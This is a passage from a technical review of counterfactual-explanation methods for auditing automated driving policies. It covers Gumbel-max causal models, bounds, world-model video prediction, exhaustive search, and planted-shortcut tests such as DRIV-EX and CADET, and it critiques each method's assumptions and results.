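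log p_j + g_j

and the outcome with the highest score occurs. Here p_j is the outcome's probability under the chosen action, and g_j is a hidden random number from a Gumbel distribution, which one obtains by drawing u_j evenly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u_j). With this choice of distribution, each outcome wins with exactly its own probability p_j. A different action changes the probabilities but leaves the g values alone. To answer a counterfactual question, one draws many sets of g values, keeps those that would have produced what actually happened, and recalculates the winner with the probabilities of the other action.

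In the collision example, the score is log 0.4 + g₁ for a collision and log 0.6 + g₂ for no collision. The car collided, so the collision had the higher score. Swerving has the same two probabilities, so the scores don't change. The Gumbel-max model therefore gives a probability of 1 that swerving would also have ended in a collision.

This answer follows from the assumption of counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i happened. A different action could have led to another outcome j only if switching to that action multiplies the probability of j by more than it multiplies the probability of i. Switching from braking to swerving changes neither probability, so under this assumption the outcome would have been the same.

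Oberst and Sontag motivate the assumption with a case that has four possible outcomes. Their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. The second outcome happened. A model that fits all these numbers can imply that the alternative would have led to the third outcome, even though the alternative makes that outcome less likely and leaves the probability of the second unchanged. Stability excludes such models, which seems sensible, but it also excludes the pedestrian who freezes or runs, whose behavior is not strange. Oberst and Sontag say that data cannot test the assumption, and they claim only that the Gumbel-max model may be realistic in some settings.

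When there are only two outcomes, the stability assumption also biases an audit towards concluding that the choice of action made no difference, which favours the operator of a crashed car. It always gives the highest probability consistent with the data that the other action would have ended the same way. For example, if braking leads to a collision with probability 0.4 and swerving with probability 0.1, then after a car brakes and collides, the probability that swerving would also have failed could be anything from 0 to 0.25. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.25.

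Oberst and Sontag proposed the model to find cases that an expert should review, not to assign blame. They tested it on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They trained a treatment policy on records that left out the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. Standard evaluation methods rated this policy above the doctors' policy that had produced the records, although it was worse. Counterfactual evaluation with the Gumbel-max model overrated the policy just as much on average, but it also produced an alternative history for each patient. About 10% of the patients had died in the records but would probably have lived under the new policy, according to the model. The researchers examined one of these patients and found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The counterfactual was false, but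 checking it exposed the policy's fault because the reviewer could consult glucose readings that the model lacked.

### Changing a few actions in a long sequence

A crash usually follows many decisions, so an auditor may want to know which mattered. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the best alternative sequence that differs from the recorded one in at most k actions. If k is 1, the result is the single change that would have helped most. This kind of explanation concerns the outcome and does not show why the policy, or the person, chose the original actions.

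They assume a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. For each recorded step, they use the Gumbel-max model to infer the hidden terms and to calculate where a different action, or a different state, would have led at that step. They then work backwards from the end. Let h(s, r, c) be the best expected total reward from state s with r steps left and c changes still available. At each step there are two options, and h is the larger of

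keep the recorded action a:  R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · h(s′, r − 1, c)

switch to the best other action b:  R(s, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, b) · h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

R is the immediate reward, the sums run over possible next states s′, and P is the counterfactual probability for that step. Each switch uses up one change, and when c reaches zero, only the recorded actions are allowed. This technique, dynamic programming, solves each small problem once and reuses the result. With 20 steps, 11 actions and at most three changes, there are about 1.16 million possible action sequences, but with five states the calculation needs only tens of thousands of operations.

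Because the effect of a changed action is uncertain, the solution is a rule that gives the next action for each state that might follow. Sampling from the model then produces specific alternative histories, and the action changes may differ from one history to another.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to records of 73 people who each received 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The actions were the 11 themes a therapist could choose for a session, and the states were five levels of severity. With up to three actions changed, the expected outcome improved only slightly for most patients, but by more than 3% for a fifth of them and by 9.5% for one. This patient's changes clustered at three points, the earliest when the depression had begun to worsen after a partial recovery. They mostly replaced work on thought patterns with planning of activities.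 A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible, because work on thought patterns is very difficult when symptoms are severe.

Her judgement is the only outside check on the result, since nobody can observe how the patient would have fared. The transition probabilities came from the same patients' sessions, where therapists may have chosen themes for reasons that a five-level severity score does not capture. Tsirtsis and colleagues also acknowledge that how useful the explanations are depends crucially on the choice of causal model. The algorithm is guaranteed to find the best sequence under the Gumbel-max model, but if that model is wrong, the sequence may not have been the best one for the patient.

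Five severity levels are also much coarser than the positions and speeds of traffic, which vary continuously. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) extend the approach to continuous states in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*. They use bijective causal models. For a given state and action, each value of the hidden term in these models leads to a different next state, so the hidden term can be worked out from the recorded outcome, as it was from the impact speed in the lorry example. They show that, in general, we can't expect an algorithm to find the best action sequence in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their method instead uses A* search, which explores the most promising partial sequences first. It is guaranteed to find the best sequence if the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a difference between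 two states can grow by at most a fixed factor in one step. This condition is hard to meet when modelling collisions, because a few centimetres can separate a near miss from an impact.

The one-to-one property is also not enough to determine what a different action would have done. In the pair of models from Yang and colleagues, the recorded outcome reveals U exactly, but the other action might still have led to U or to −U. A further assumption has to connect the two actions. In the lorry example, the assumption was that a slippery road lengthens the stopping distance wherever the car starts to brake.

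### Bounds in place of a single answer

Instead of choosing one causal model, an auditor can calculate the range of answers across all the models that fit. With two actions and two outcomes, every occasion belongs to one of four types: both actions collide, only braking does, only swerving does, or neither does. The tests fix the total probability of the types in which braking collides, and likewise for swerving, but leave the share of each type open. Let p be the probability of a collision under the action taken, which did end in a collision, and q the probability under the alternative. The chance that the alternative would also have led to a collision then lies between

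max(0, (p + q − 1) / p)  and  min(1, q / p)

| Action taken, p | Alternative, q | Range of possible answers | Gumbel-max answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.75 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.33 to 0.44 | 0.44 |

The test results leave the original question completely open, but they can answer others fairly well. An alternative that nearly always fails in tests would probably have failed this time too, and one that rarely fails would probably have worked.

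In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) derive bounds of this kind for every step of a recorded sequence. Earlier exact methods had to consider every way of assigning a next state to each state-action pair. With five states and 11 actions, there are 5⁵⁵ such assignments. Lally and colleagues prove that simple formulas give the same bounds. In their tests, calculating the bounds was 4 to 250 times as fast as calculating Gumbel-max probabilities.

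They also narrow the bounds with two optional assumptions, counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that observing an outcome not lower its probability under the alternative action, and not raise the probability of outcomes that could have happened but did not. In the collision example, monotonicity alone gives a range of 0.4 to 1, and adding stability narrows it to exactly 1. The pedestrian who freezes or runs violates both assumptions.

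The width of the bounds depends mainly on how random the environment is. In a grid-navigation task where moves mostly go as intended, the average width without assumptions was 0.10, compared with 0.65 in a more random version. Both assumptions together reduced these widths only to 0.08 and 0.55. Lally and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are not overly restrictive. But their average leaves out every transition with an upper bound of zero. Ruling transitions out is one of the main effects of stability, so the average may understate the effect of the assumptions, which fully determine the result in the collision example.

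One of their experiments shows why a causal model can appear sound and still mislead. They used recorded paths in the more random grid to predict a different policy's average performance, then compared the predictions with the true average. The Gumbel-max model's prediction was close, and the averaged bounds contained the true value. But averages are identifiable, so any model that fits the data should pass this test if there are enough paths. Passing it is therefore no evidence that the model is right about a particular path.

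To measure the harm from relying on the wrong model, Lally and colleagues calculated how well the recommended alternative actions would do under the least favourable model that fits. In the sepsis simulation, actions chosen with the Gumbel-max model had an average worst-case value of −85, compared with 1,660 for actions chosen using the bounds. The bounds method maximises this worst-case value, so its figure had to be at least as high, but the size of the gap shows how much can depend on an untestable choice of model.

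A follow-up, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), also allows for uncertain transition probabilities, as when they are estimated from limited data. It uses the bounds to find alternative actions that guarantee a chosen expected return under every admissible model, while minimizing the largest number of changes that might be needed. An auditor could use this to argue that a small correction would have met a standard whichever admissible model is true. But the guarantee covers only the expected return, so it does not show that the correction would have prevented a particular crash.

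### Video predictions that ignore what happened

Tables of transition probabilities are unrealistic for traffic seen through a camera. Developers increasingly use driving world models, neural networks that generate video of the road ahead from past frames and a planned path for the car. Several developers say that their models can produce counterfactuals by generating video for a different path. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that this procedure leaves out abduction. The network receives the frames from before the change of action but not the recording of what came next. If a red car later pulled out of a side street in the recording, the network may still generate a convincing video in which the street stays empty.

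To measure the problem, they used the driving simulator CARLA, which could show what would really have happened. They ran each of 186 cases three times. The first run was the recording, in which another vehicle pulled out, cut in or braked. The second repeated the same events while the controlled car accelerated, slowed or stopped, which gave the true counterfactual. In the third, the car took the same alternative action, but the other vehicle never made its move. Each run lasted 2.5 seconds, and in the second and third the car's action changed after 1.5 seconds.

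They then tested two published world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, comparing their direct predictions with those of a method that adds the missing evidence. The method estimates the distance of everything visible in the recording, redraws the scene from where the camera would have been, and uses the world model to fill in only what the recording does not cover. A score of 1 means the generated video resembles the true counterfactual as closely as possible, 0 means it matches the run without the event, and 0.5 means it is equally similar to both.

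| World model and event | Direct prediction | With evidence from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Vista, vehicle pulls out | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Vista, vehicle cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Vista, vehicle ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| DrivingWorld, vehicle pulls out | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| DrivingWorld, vehicle cuts in | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| DrivingWorld, vehicle ahead brakes | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Most direct predictions were closer to the run in which nothing happened. Overall, the extra evidence raised the score from 0.38 to 0.70 for Vista and from 0.31 to 0.67 for DrivingWorld. The vehicle that pulls out is the clearest case because it first becomes visible after the change of action. Braking by the vehicle ahead is a poor test because that vehicle also looks larger when the controlled car speeds up. These scores come from one image-comparison network, and another gave a similar pattern.

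The score reflects whether a vehicle pulled out, but hardly whether it was the right vehicle in the right place. When Zhang and colleagues supplied evidence from a different case with a similar event, the score was still 0.62 for Vista and 0.64 for DrivingWorld, almost as high as with the right recording. A separate measure of visual difference did expose the substitution, rising from 0.225 to 0.564 for Vista and from 0.261 to 0.556 for DrivingWorld. Both world models were also working with footage unlike their training data, so their direct predictions might be better on real video, but they would still have no information about what happened after the last frame they received.

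Zhang and colleagues also warn that the surrounding vehicles follow a script and do not react to the controlled car. This assumption makes the true counterfactual available, and they consider it reasonable for about a second, roughly the time a driver takes to respond, but it fails over longer periods. In their example, a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed keeps walking in the redrawn scene. Their method can therefore help reconstruct what the camera would have recorded just after a different action, but often not whether a crash would have been avoided, since that may depend on how road users respond to each other over several seconds. They acknowledge that using the approach to assess liability would require road users that react.

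### Fixing the random numbers

A simulator with reactive road users seems to avoid the whole problem. It generates the same random numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Yang and colleagues describe copying the simulator's state at a chosen moment and running it twice with the same seed, once with the original action and once with another. The two runs share all their hidden conditions, so abduction is unnecessary and the comparison has exactly one answer. Methods that explain a policy by rerunning a simulated scene can use this approach.

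The reply is correct for events inside the simulator, but the answer depends on how the programmer used the random numbers. In the collision example, one programmer might write that swerving fails when u is below 0.4, and another that it fails when u is above 0.6. Both simulators reproduce the measured collision rates, and repeating a run in either one always gives the same result. But after a braking collision, swerving always fails in one and always succeeds in the other. A less visible version arises if swerving makes the program draw an extra random number. Every later draw then shifts by one place, and a number that would have set a pedestrian's walking speed might instead set the delay before another driver brakes. The two runs have the same seed but no longer share the same conditions. To avoid this, a simulator can give each road user a separate stream of random numbers.

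A crash on a real road has no seed to copy. The auditor has to infer from the record how slippery the road was, what the other driver had noticed and what that driver was about to do, and then rely on a simulator to predict how these would have affected the outcome of a different action. Running many seeds that fit the record gives a distribution of outcomes, but only under that simulator's causal model. Repeating the runs with a simulator that connects the actions differently would show whether the conclusion depends on that model.

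## Controlled experiments in which the right answer is known

Running a policy can confirm that an edit changes its decision, but it can't rule out a smaller edit that would also change it or show that the explanation includes the feature that matters most. To measure how often a method misses the smallest edit or the most important feature, researchers need cases in which they already know both.

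Researchers can get cases with a known right answer in two ways. If the policy's environment is small enough, a computer can run the policy on every input that could matter. Otherwise, researchers can train a policy with a deliberate fault, such as braking for mailboxes, and see whether the explanation method finds it.

An explanation is right here if it correctly describes the policy, even if the policy drives badly. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct label from the features the model uses to predict it, and judges explanations by the features the model uses. For a policy that brakes for mailboxes, the correct explanation names the mailbox. When a policy has learned from ordinary driving data, nobody has a list of the features it uses, so if an explanation looks odd, researchers can't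 tell whether the policy or the method is at fault. They can remove this doubt by planting a fault, as long as they confirm that the policy learned it.

### Checking every nearby state

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) presents an exhaustive search method for policies that always choose the same action in the same state. Each state must be a short list of variables with a few possible values each, and the method needs only query access to the policy. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical variables, such as grid row and column, plus 1 for each categorical variable, such as colour, that differs.

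The search is breadth-first, which means that it visits all the states one step away before any that are two steps away:

1. Put the state in which the policy made its decision in a queue.
2. Take the next state from the queue and run the policy on it.
3. If the action is the same as the original one, add the state to the "robustness region" and put its unvisited neighbours, the states one unit away from it, in the queue.
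4. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and do not search beyond it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

The robustness region therefore contains every state that the search can reach without the action changing on the way. The minimal counterfactuals are the recorded states closest to the original. The search can't miss any of them, because every state closer to the original has the original action, so nothing blocks the path. An auditor gets proof that no smaller edit exists and a full list of the equally small ones, so a company can't pick the most flattering one. The user chooses the variables, though, and Elashkin and Grumberg note that a different choice can change which states count as neighbours.

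They tried the method on Taxi, a standard test in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger from one of four landmarks and drives to another. The taxi's row and column, the passenger's location (a landmark or inside the taxi) and the destination make 500 possible states. In one state where the taxi is at the passenger's landmark, an untrained policy drives north into a wall, and its region has 9 states. The trained policy picks up the passenger, and its region has 3 states that differ only in the destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger changes the action. A competent policy should behave this way, since the destination hardly matters until the passenger is on board.

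In another state, the taxi still has to drive to the passenger. A half-trained policy goes the wrong way, with a region of 1 state, while the fully trained policy goes south, with a region of 125. Elashkin and Grumberg interpret this growth as mastery, because the policy keeps heading south for many combinations of passenger and destination. But they also interpret the shrinking pick-up region as mastery, so an auditor has to know the task to interpret a region's size. A policy that always drove south would have a region of all 500 states. A large region also doesn't mean the decision is far from changing. In the state with a region of 125, moving the taxi one cell makes the trained policy go west.

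In MiniGrid, another simple test, an agent crosses an empty room to a goal. The trained policy's decision to move forward held across a region of 16 states in one position and only 2 in another, where placing the agent one cell higher made it turn instead. Elashkin and Grumberg call the second decision brittle and expect a little noise to change it. But an empty room usually has several equally short routes, so turning one cell earlier need not be a mistake, and they don't report that the policy did worse from there.

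They also acknowledge that the search visits hypothetical states without checking whether the system could reach them from where it started. In Taxi, only 404 of the 500 states can occur. In the other 96, the passenger is waiting at their destination. Many of the 404 can occur on some trips but not on this one. For example, the destination never changes during a trip, so the taxi could not get from one of the three pick-up states to another. A count of 125 states may therefore overstate the range of real situations in which the taxi would go south. An auditor could remove the impossible states from the count in Taxi, but nobody has a list of them for street traffic.

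The number of queries also grows quickly. Even a shortened search, which stops at the distance of the first counterfactual, has to check every state up to that distance. If a policy observes 25 numbers, like the highway policy described earlier, and each number can move up or down in steps, there are 22,151 states within three steps of the original and about 2.9 million within five. Exact search is therefore best suited to small problems, where it could be used to measure how often faster methods miss the smallest edit. Elashkin and Grumberg did not make that comparison or plant any faults, so their results give examples of exact answers but do not test whether other methods find them.

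### Planting shortcuts in a planner that reads text

In *DRIV-EX*, Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) planted faults. They used LC-LLM, a planner made by training a language model on written descriptions of motorway traffic, drawn from drone recordings of German roads. Each description lists the car's speed, acceleration, type and size, its positions over the last two seconds, and the type, speed and distance of each nearby vehicle. The planner outputs a digit for its lane-change decision and a path for the next four seconds.

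DRIV-EX looks for an edited description x that solves

min over x:  c(x°, x)   subject to   y* = argmax over z of P(z | y₍<T₎, x)

Here x° is the original description, and the penalty c increases as the text moves away from the original or becomes less fluent. T is the point at which the planner writes its decision digit, and y₍<T₎ is the text it writes before T. The condition requires the target decision y* to be the most likely digit. Wachter and colleagues' objective weighs changing the decision against staying close to the original, whereas this one requires the decision to change, although the search can still fail to find a text that changes it.

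Text is hard to search because there are no small steps between "car" and "truck", but language models represent each token (a word or part of a number) as a vector, which can change gradually. DRIV-EX starts from the vectors of the original description. In each round it replaces every vector with the nearest real token, runs the planner on the result, and uses the gradient to find how the vectors should move to make the target decision more likely.

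The text that comes out of this search is often garbled, so DRIV-EX uses it only as a guide. A second copy of the language model, trained to write scene descriptions, rewrites the scene one token at a time. At each position it chooses the token with the highest value of

ℓ + B + B′

where ℓ measures how naturally the token continues the text, B favours tokens close to the result of the gradient search, and B′ favours tokens close to the original. After 15 rounds, DRIV-EX returns the version closest to the original among those that change the decision.

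For the main test, Cardiel and colleagues chose scenes in which the planner had made a safe decision and tried to make it choose a dangerous one. They counted a result as a success if the decision changed, every item was of the right type and within the range of the training data, and the text had a similarity score of at least 0.95 with the original.

| Language model | Scenes | DRIV-EX succeeded | Best alternative succeeded | Difference in scenes |
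|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 75 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 2 |
| Mistral | 49 | 69.4% | 57.1% | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 90 | 34.4% | 30.0% | 4 |

The lead over other methods is therefore only a few scenes. The researchers also tuned all the methods on the 75 Llama3 scenes, which include most of the scenes for the other two models, because they had too few to set any aside. Some of the edits were also unnecessary. When the researchers restored original values wherever this gave a better counterfactual, success rose to 65.3%, 75.5% and 55.6%. An auditor who read the unrefined versions, especially for Qwen2.5, might mistake an edit that had no effect for a reason behind the decision.

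Cardiel and colleagues planted shortcuts in the Llama3 planner by retraining it on altered data. For one version, they labelled every vehicle that moved to the left lane as a car and every one that moved to the right lane as a truck. For the other, they changed the last digit of the surrounding vehicles' speeds, so that 1, 4 or 7 went with a move left, 2, 5 or 8 with staying in lane, and 3, 6 or 9 with a move right.

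Tests confirmed that both planners had learned their shortcuts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the planner with the vehicle shortcut scored 0.95 for predicting lane changes in data that contained the shortcut, 0.59 in ordinary data and 0.26 in data where the shortcut was reversed. The planner with the digit shortcut scored 0.99, 0.43 and 0.06 in the same three conditions. A normal planner scored 0.91 on ordinary data, less than either faulty planner scored on data containing its shortcut, so a company that tested only on data with the same flaw would have judged the faulty planners to be better.

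DRIV-EX found the vehicle shortcut easily. It changed the vehicle type in 17 of the 19 successful counterfactuals (89.5%), compared with 8.0% of other tokens. In 16 of the 19, the change also followed the shortcut, for example from car to truck to produce a move right. The digit shortcut was harder to find. DRIV-EX changed 52.9% of the last digits, compared with 5.3% of other tokens, and 34.0% of the last digits changed to a value that fitted the shortcut. So about 64% of the changed digits fitted it, compared with about a third if the changes were random.

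A single counterfactual that changes a last digit would tell an auditor very little, because a change in another car's speed from 101.70 to 101.79 km/h, for example, looks like noise. The pattern is visible only across many counterfactuals, where last digits change ten times as often as anything else. This supports the earlier argument for studying distributions of counterfactuals. These rates exclude failed searches.

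### A suspected fault and an attempted repair

Cardiel and colleagues then searched for faults they had not planted. In 33 counterfactuals that changed the ordinary Llama3 planner's decision from staying in lane to a dangerous move right, the decision depended heavily on the car's sideways speed, which DRIV-EX edited in more than half of the cases. The original speeds were at most 0.43 km/h to the right, and the edited ones were between 0.47 and 4.0 km/h. The researchers concluded that the planner had learned to use sideways speed as a shortcut and put it ahead of safety.

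The evidence for this is weaker than for the planted faults. A car that drifts right at 4 km/h has probably begun to change lanes, so its sideways speed is a sensible basis for predicting that it will finish. But that speed is an effect of a decision already made, like the brake light in de Haan and colleagues' account of causal confusion. The edited descriptions are also inconsistent, because DRIV-EX can change the car's speed but not its listed positions over the last two seconds. At 4 km/h a car moves sideways by more than a metre every second, yet the listed positions still show it driving straight. The result therefore shows that the planner follows the stated speed when the two disagree, but not how it would treat a car that had really been drifting.

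To check their diagnosis, the researchers retrained the planner without sideways speed and acceleration. Over 24,000 scenes, predicted collisions fell from 753 to 736 (3.1% in both cases). They describe this as a gain in safety, but the difference of 17 may only be variation between two training runs. Removing all speeds and accelerations reduced predicted collisions to 631 (2.6%), but nearly doubled the error in the planner's predictions of how far forward the car would travel.

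The meaning of these collisions is also unclear. To choose dangerous scenes, Cardiel and colleagues looked for recorded drives that would lead to an impact within four seconds at constant velocity. They found 809 among the same 24,000 scenes, all following paths that human drivers had taken. If they counted the planner's collisions in the same way, a planner that copied the drivers perfectly would score worse than the one they set out to repair. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that sideways speed was a fault.

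DRIV-EX needs white-box access because it uses the planner's gradients, so a regulator with only query access could not run the search. The edited text must have as many tokens as the original, so the method can't add or remove a vehicle. It also can't edit images.

### Separating influence from relevance

Planners that work from cameras have no written description to edit, but many turn the images into an internal list of detected objects, each represented by a vector, and plan a path from that list. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from an institute of the carmaker Geely, uses this list to look for shortcuts. The method replaces each object's vector in turn with a neutral one, reruns the planning stage and measures how far the path moves. It then divides each shift by the largest one in the frame, which gives each object an influence I between 0 and 1.

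This is not strictly a counterfactual explanation, because it does not look for the smallest change. Removing a cyclist shows whether the path depends on the cyclist, but not how much further away the cyclist would have to be for the path to change. The neutral vector may also be unlike anything in the planner's training data, so the replacement itself could cause part of the shift in the path. As with single-feature edits, removing one object at a time can miss a dependency.

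High influence is not a fault in itself, since a planner should respond to the car in front. CADET therefore also estimates whether each object could matter physically:

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

Here c is the detector's confidence in the object, and π measures how far the object or its projected motion overlaps the strip of road that the car will use. The urgency τ rises from 0 towards 1 as the time to collision gets shorter. The weight ω depends on the type of object and is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The score for a suspected shortcut is then

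I × (1 − ρ) × (1 + λσ)

where σ measures how much an object's influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, and λ sets the weight of that term. If ρ is 0.6 or more, CADET sets the score to zero. It flags an object if the score is above 0.5.

To test the formula, Guo and colleagues built SpurGen, a benchmark of 400 simple simulated scenes. Its hand-written planner brakes for real hazards, but it also has two planted shortcuts. It brakes for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards in sunshine. On average, the mailboxes had an influence of 0.84 and a ρ of 0.06, which gives a score of 0.79 without the σ term. CADET would flag an object with these values. Vehicles ahead or cutting in had an influence of 0.76, but their average ρ of 0.78 keeps CADET from flagging them.

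The table compares CADET with simpler rules. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were shortcuts, recall is the share of shortcuts that the rule flagged, and F1 combines the two.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence only | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physics score only | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Influence that varies between conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

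Influence alone also flags cars that the planner is right to brake for, while the physics score alone also flags roadside trees that the planner ignores. Combining them avoids both errors, and adding noise to the objects' positions, speeds and confidence barely reduced the F1. But the planted shortcuts fit the formula closely, since they involve stationary objects that are mostly clear of the road. When the planner relied on its shortcuts only weakly, the F1 fell to 0.61. A separate test with made-up scores included shortcut objects that seemed physically relevant and whose influence varied between conditions. Combining influence with ρ found only 19% of these. Adding the σ term raised this to 77%, but it requires measurements of the same object in several conditions, which a single recorded drive does not provide.

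### A stability test that cannot fail

Guo and colleagues also tried deleting the flagged objects from the planner's internal list to see whether this made the planner more stable. One test of stability is to remove all the physically irrelevant objects and measure how much the path changes, with a score of 1 for no change. The researchers noticed that some repairs pass this test automatically. If the repair and the test both delete every object with ρ below 0.2, the test has nothing left to remove, so the score is exactly 1.00 whether or not the planner ever relied on those objects.

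They therefore designed two tests that do not use ρ. One removes objects that the simulation had placed well clear of the road, and the other inserts a new roadside object. In the insertion test, deleting the objects flagged by CADET raised stability from 0.82 to 0.97. Deleting everything with a low ρ raised it to 0.99, but this removed 67% of all objects, most of which the planner had ignored. A stability score therefore means little unless we also know how much of the scene the repair discards.

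### The audit of SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a published planner trained on real driving, using 81 frames from the nuScenes dataset. Removing a relevant object (ρ of at least 0.6) changed the path by 4.6% on average, about 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one (ρ below 0.2), which changed it by 0.5%. But removing the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the path by 4.8% on average, as much as removing an average relevant object. They conclude that the planner mostly responds to the right objects but sometimes relies heavily on one that can't matter.

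This last comparison is between the largest of many values and an average. The frames contained 64 relevant objects, fewer than one per frame, but more than 3,000 irrelevant ones, or about 40 per frame. The largest of 40 values is usually far above their mean. If the influence of irrelevant objects followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5%, for example, the largest of 40 would average about 2.1%. The measured 4.8% is more than twice that, so some frames may well contain real outliers. Comparing the most influential irrelevant object with the most influential relevant one in the same frame would be a fairer test.

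The researchers also reset the planner's memory at every frame. In normal use, SparseDrive carries information over from earlier frames, which could make it less dependent on a stray object or add dependencies that this audit can't find. They didn't run a closed-loop test either, so it is unknown whether a 5% change to one planned path would affect how the car drives.

Real frames have no labels for which objects are irrelevant, so Guo and colleagues had to fall back on the stability test that uses ρ for SparseDrive. Deleting the flagged objects raised the score only from 0.887 to 0.896, even though they regard this test as an upper bound on the true effect. The average distance from the human driver's path grew from 0.89 m to 0.96 m. They argue that this open-loop error can't show what a planner relies on. Open-loop scores are indeed a poor guide to driving, but that leaves no good evidence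 that the repair made SparseDrive safer.

### When caution looks like a fault

The audit's accuracy depends on the physics score, ρ, which can be too low for an object that gives a legitimate reason for caution. Suppose a planner slows down beside a parked van because a child might step out from behind it. The van is stationary and outside the car's path, so π, τ and therefore ρ are all 0. If the van has more influence than anything else in the frame, CADET gives it a score of 1 and flags it as a shortcut, although a careful driver would slow down too. The same happens with a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, despite the higher weight for pedestrians, because that weight is multiplied by zero.

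Detection confidence causes a different error. At night, a detector might report a pedestrian in the car's path with a confidence of only 0.3. Even if π and the class weight are both 1, ρ is then 0.3. If the planner responds to the pedestrian more than to anything else, the score is 0.7 and CADET flags the pedestrian. The formula treats doubt about whether an object exists as evidence that it can't matter. In an audit this is a false alarm, but the repair would delete a real person from the planner's list. Guo and colleagues write that the threshold on ρ guarantees that CADET never flags a physically plausible object, but the guarantee covers only objects with a high ρ. Even in their own benchmark, CADET occasionally flagged a slow, distant vehicle that was about to cut in.

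Dividing by the largest shift in the frame creates further false alarms, because one object always has an influence of 1, even on a quiet road where no object moves the path by more than a few millimetres. CADET flags that object if its ρ is below 0.5. An auditor should therefore check the size of the original shift as well as the score. The threshold also makes CADET miss some serious faults, such as a planner braking far too hard for cyclists ahead. A cyclist in the car's path has a high ρ, so CADET sets the score to zero.

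### From planted faults to unknown ones

Recovering a planted fault shows that a method can find faults of that kind and strength. The vehicle shortcut, for instance, was present in every lane change in the planner's training data and involved an item DRIV-EX could edit. Cardiel and colleagues also knew which token to count. Someone looking for an unknown fault has none of these advantages. If a camera-based planner braked whenever the asphalt looked wet, CADET could not flag this because wet asphalt is not an object on the planner's list.

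Precision on planted faults also depends on how common the faults are. In SpurGen, about 15% of the objects triggered a shortcut, and CADET wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the others. If 1% of objects triggered a shortcut in real traffic, the same error rates would give 89 correct flags and about 80 false ones per 10,000 objects. Precision would fall from 0.95 to about 0.53.

Even a correct explanation does not show whether the feature a model relies on is a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives an example in which making a watermark more visible changes an image classifier's decision, while the feature that should determine the decision stays the same. This suggests a shortcut only if one already knows that the watermark is irrelevant. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque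 Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The explanations correctly showed that the networks relied on the markers for the left and right sides of the body, but presented them in the same way as cloudiness in the lungs. Recognizing that only the markers were a shortcut took knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from. The researchers made the mailboxes in SpurGen shortcuts, but nobody had done that for sideways speed in the Llama3 planner, so whether it is a shortcut remains open to argument.

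The X-ray case also shows that testing on more data won't expose a model's reliance on a misleading feature if that feature accompanies the right answer in every population available for testing. Counterfactual edits can help because they can separate features that always occur together in recordings, such as a mailbox and a reason to brake, but someone still has to decide which of the two the policy should have used.

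A search that finds no fault may have missed one. An auditor who can get copies of the planner retrained could estimate this risk by planting faults of several kinds and strengths in them and counting how many the method misses. The estimate would apply to faults like the planted ones, so its usefulness depends on how well the auditor can guess which faults the planner might have.

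## Edited scenes shown to driving models

DRIV-EX edits written descriptions of traffic, and CADET replaces entries in a planner's internal list of objects. Many driving models take camera images as input, so changing their input means editing an image. Searching directly over pixels tends to produce adversarial perturbations, so researchers use generative models, neural networks that produce realistic images. Some methods search a generative model's settings for a small change that flips the driving model's decision. Others erase or insert a chosen object and measure how the driving model's output changes.

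### Searching with an image generator

An image generator G turns a list of numbers z into a picture. The search for an edited scene begins with inversion, which finds the z that best reproduces the original photograph. It then adjusts z until the picture changes the driving model's decision, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point. G was trained on street scenes, so its pictures should look like street scenes.

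The design of the generator limits what the search can find. STEEX, which Jacob and colleagues published in 2022, draws each picture from a map that labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. The search changes how each labelled region looks but keeps the map fixed. Zemni, Chen and colleagues point out in *OCTET* that STEEX therefore can't show whether an object's position matters. It also tends to restyle every car in the picture when only one affects the decision.

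Their own method, OCTET, builds each picture from up to 40 "blobs", which usually correspond to separate objects. Blob k has five numbers φₖ for its position, size, shape and angle, and a vector ψₖ for its appearance. With f as the driving model and y′ as the target decision, OCTET solves

min over z:  L(f(G(z)), y′) + λ · Σₖ (|φₖ − φₖ°| + |ψₖ − ψₖ°|)

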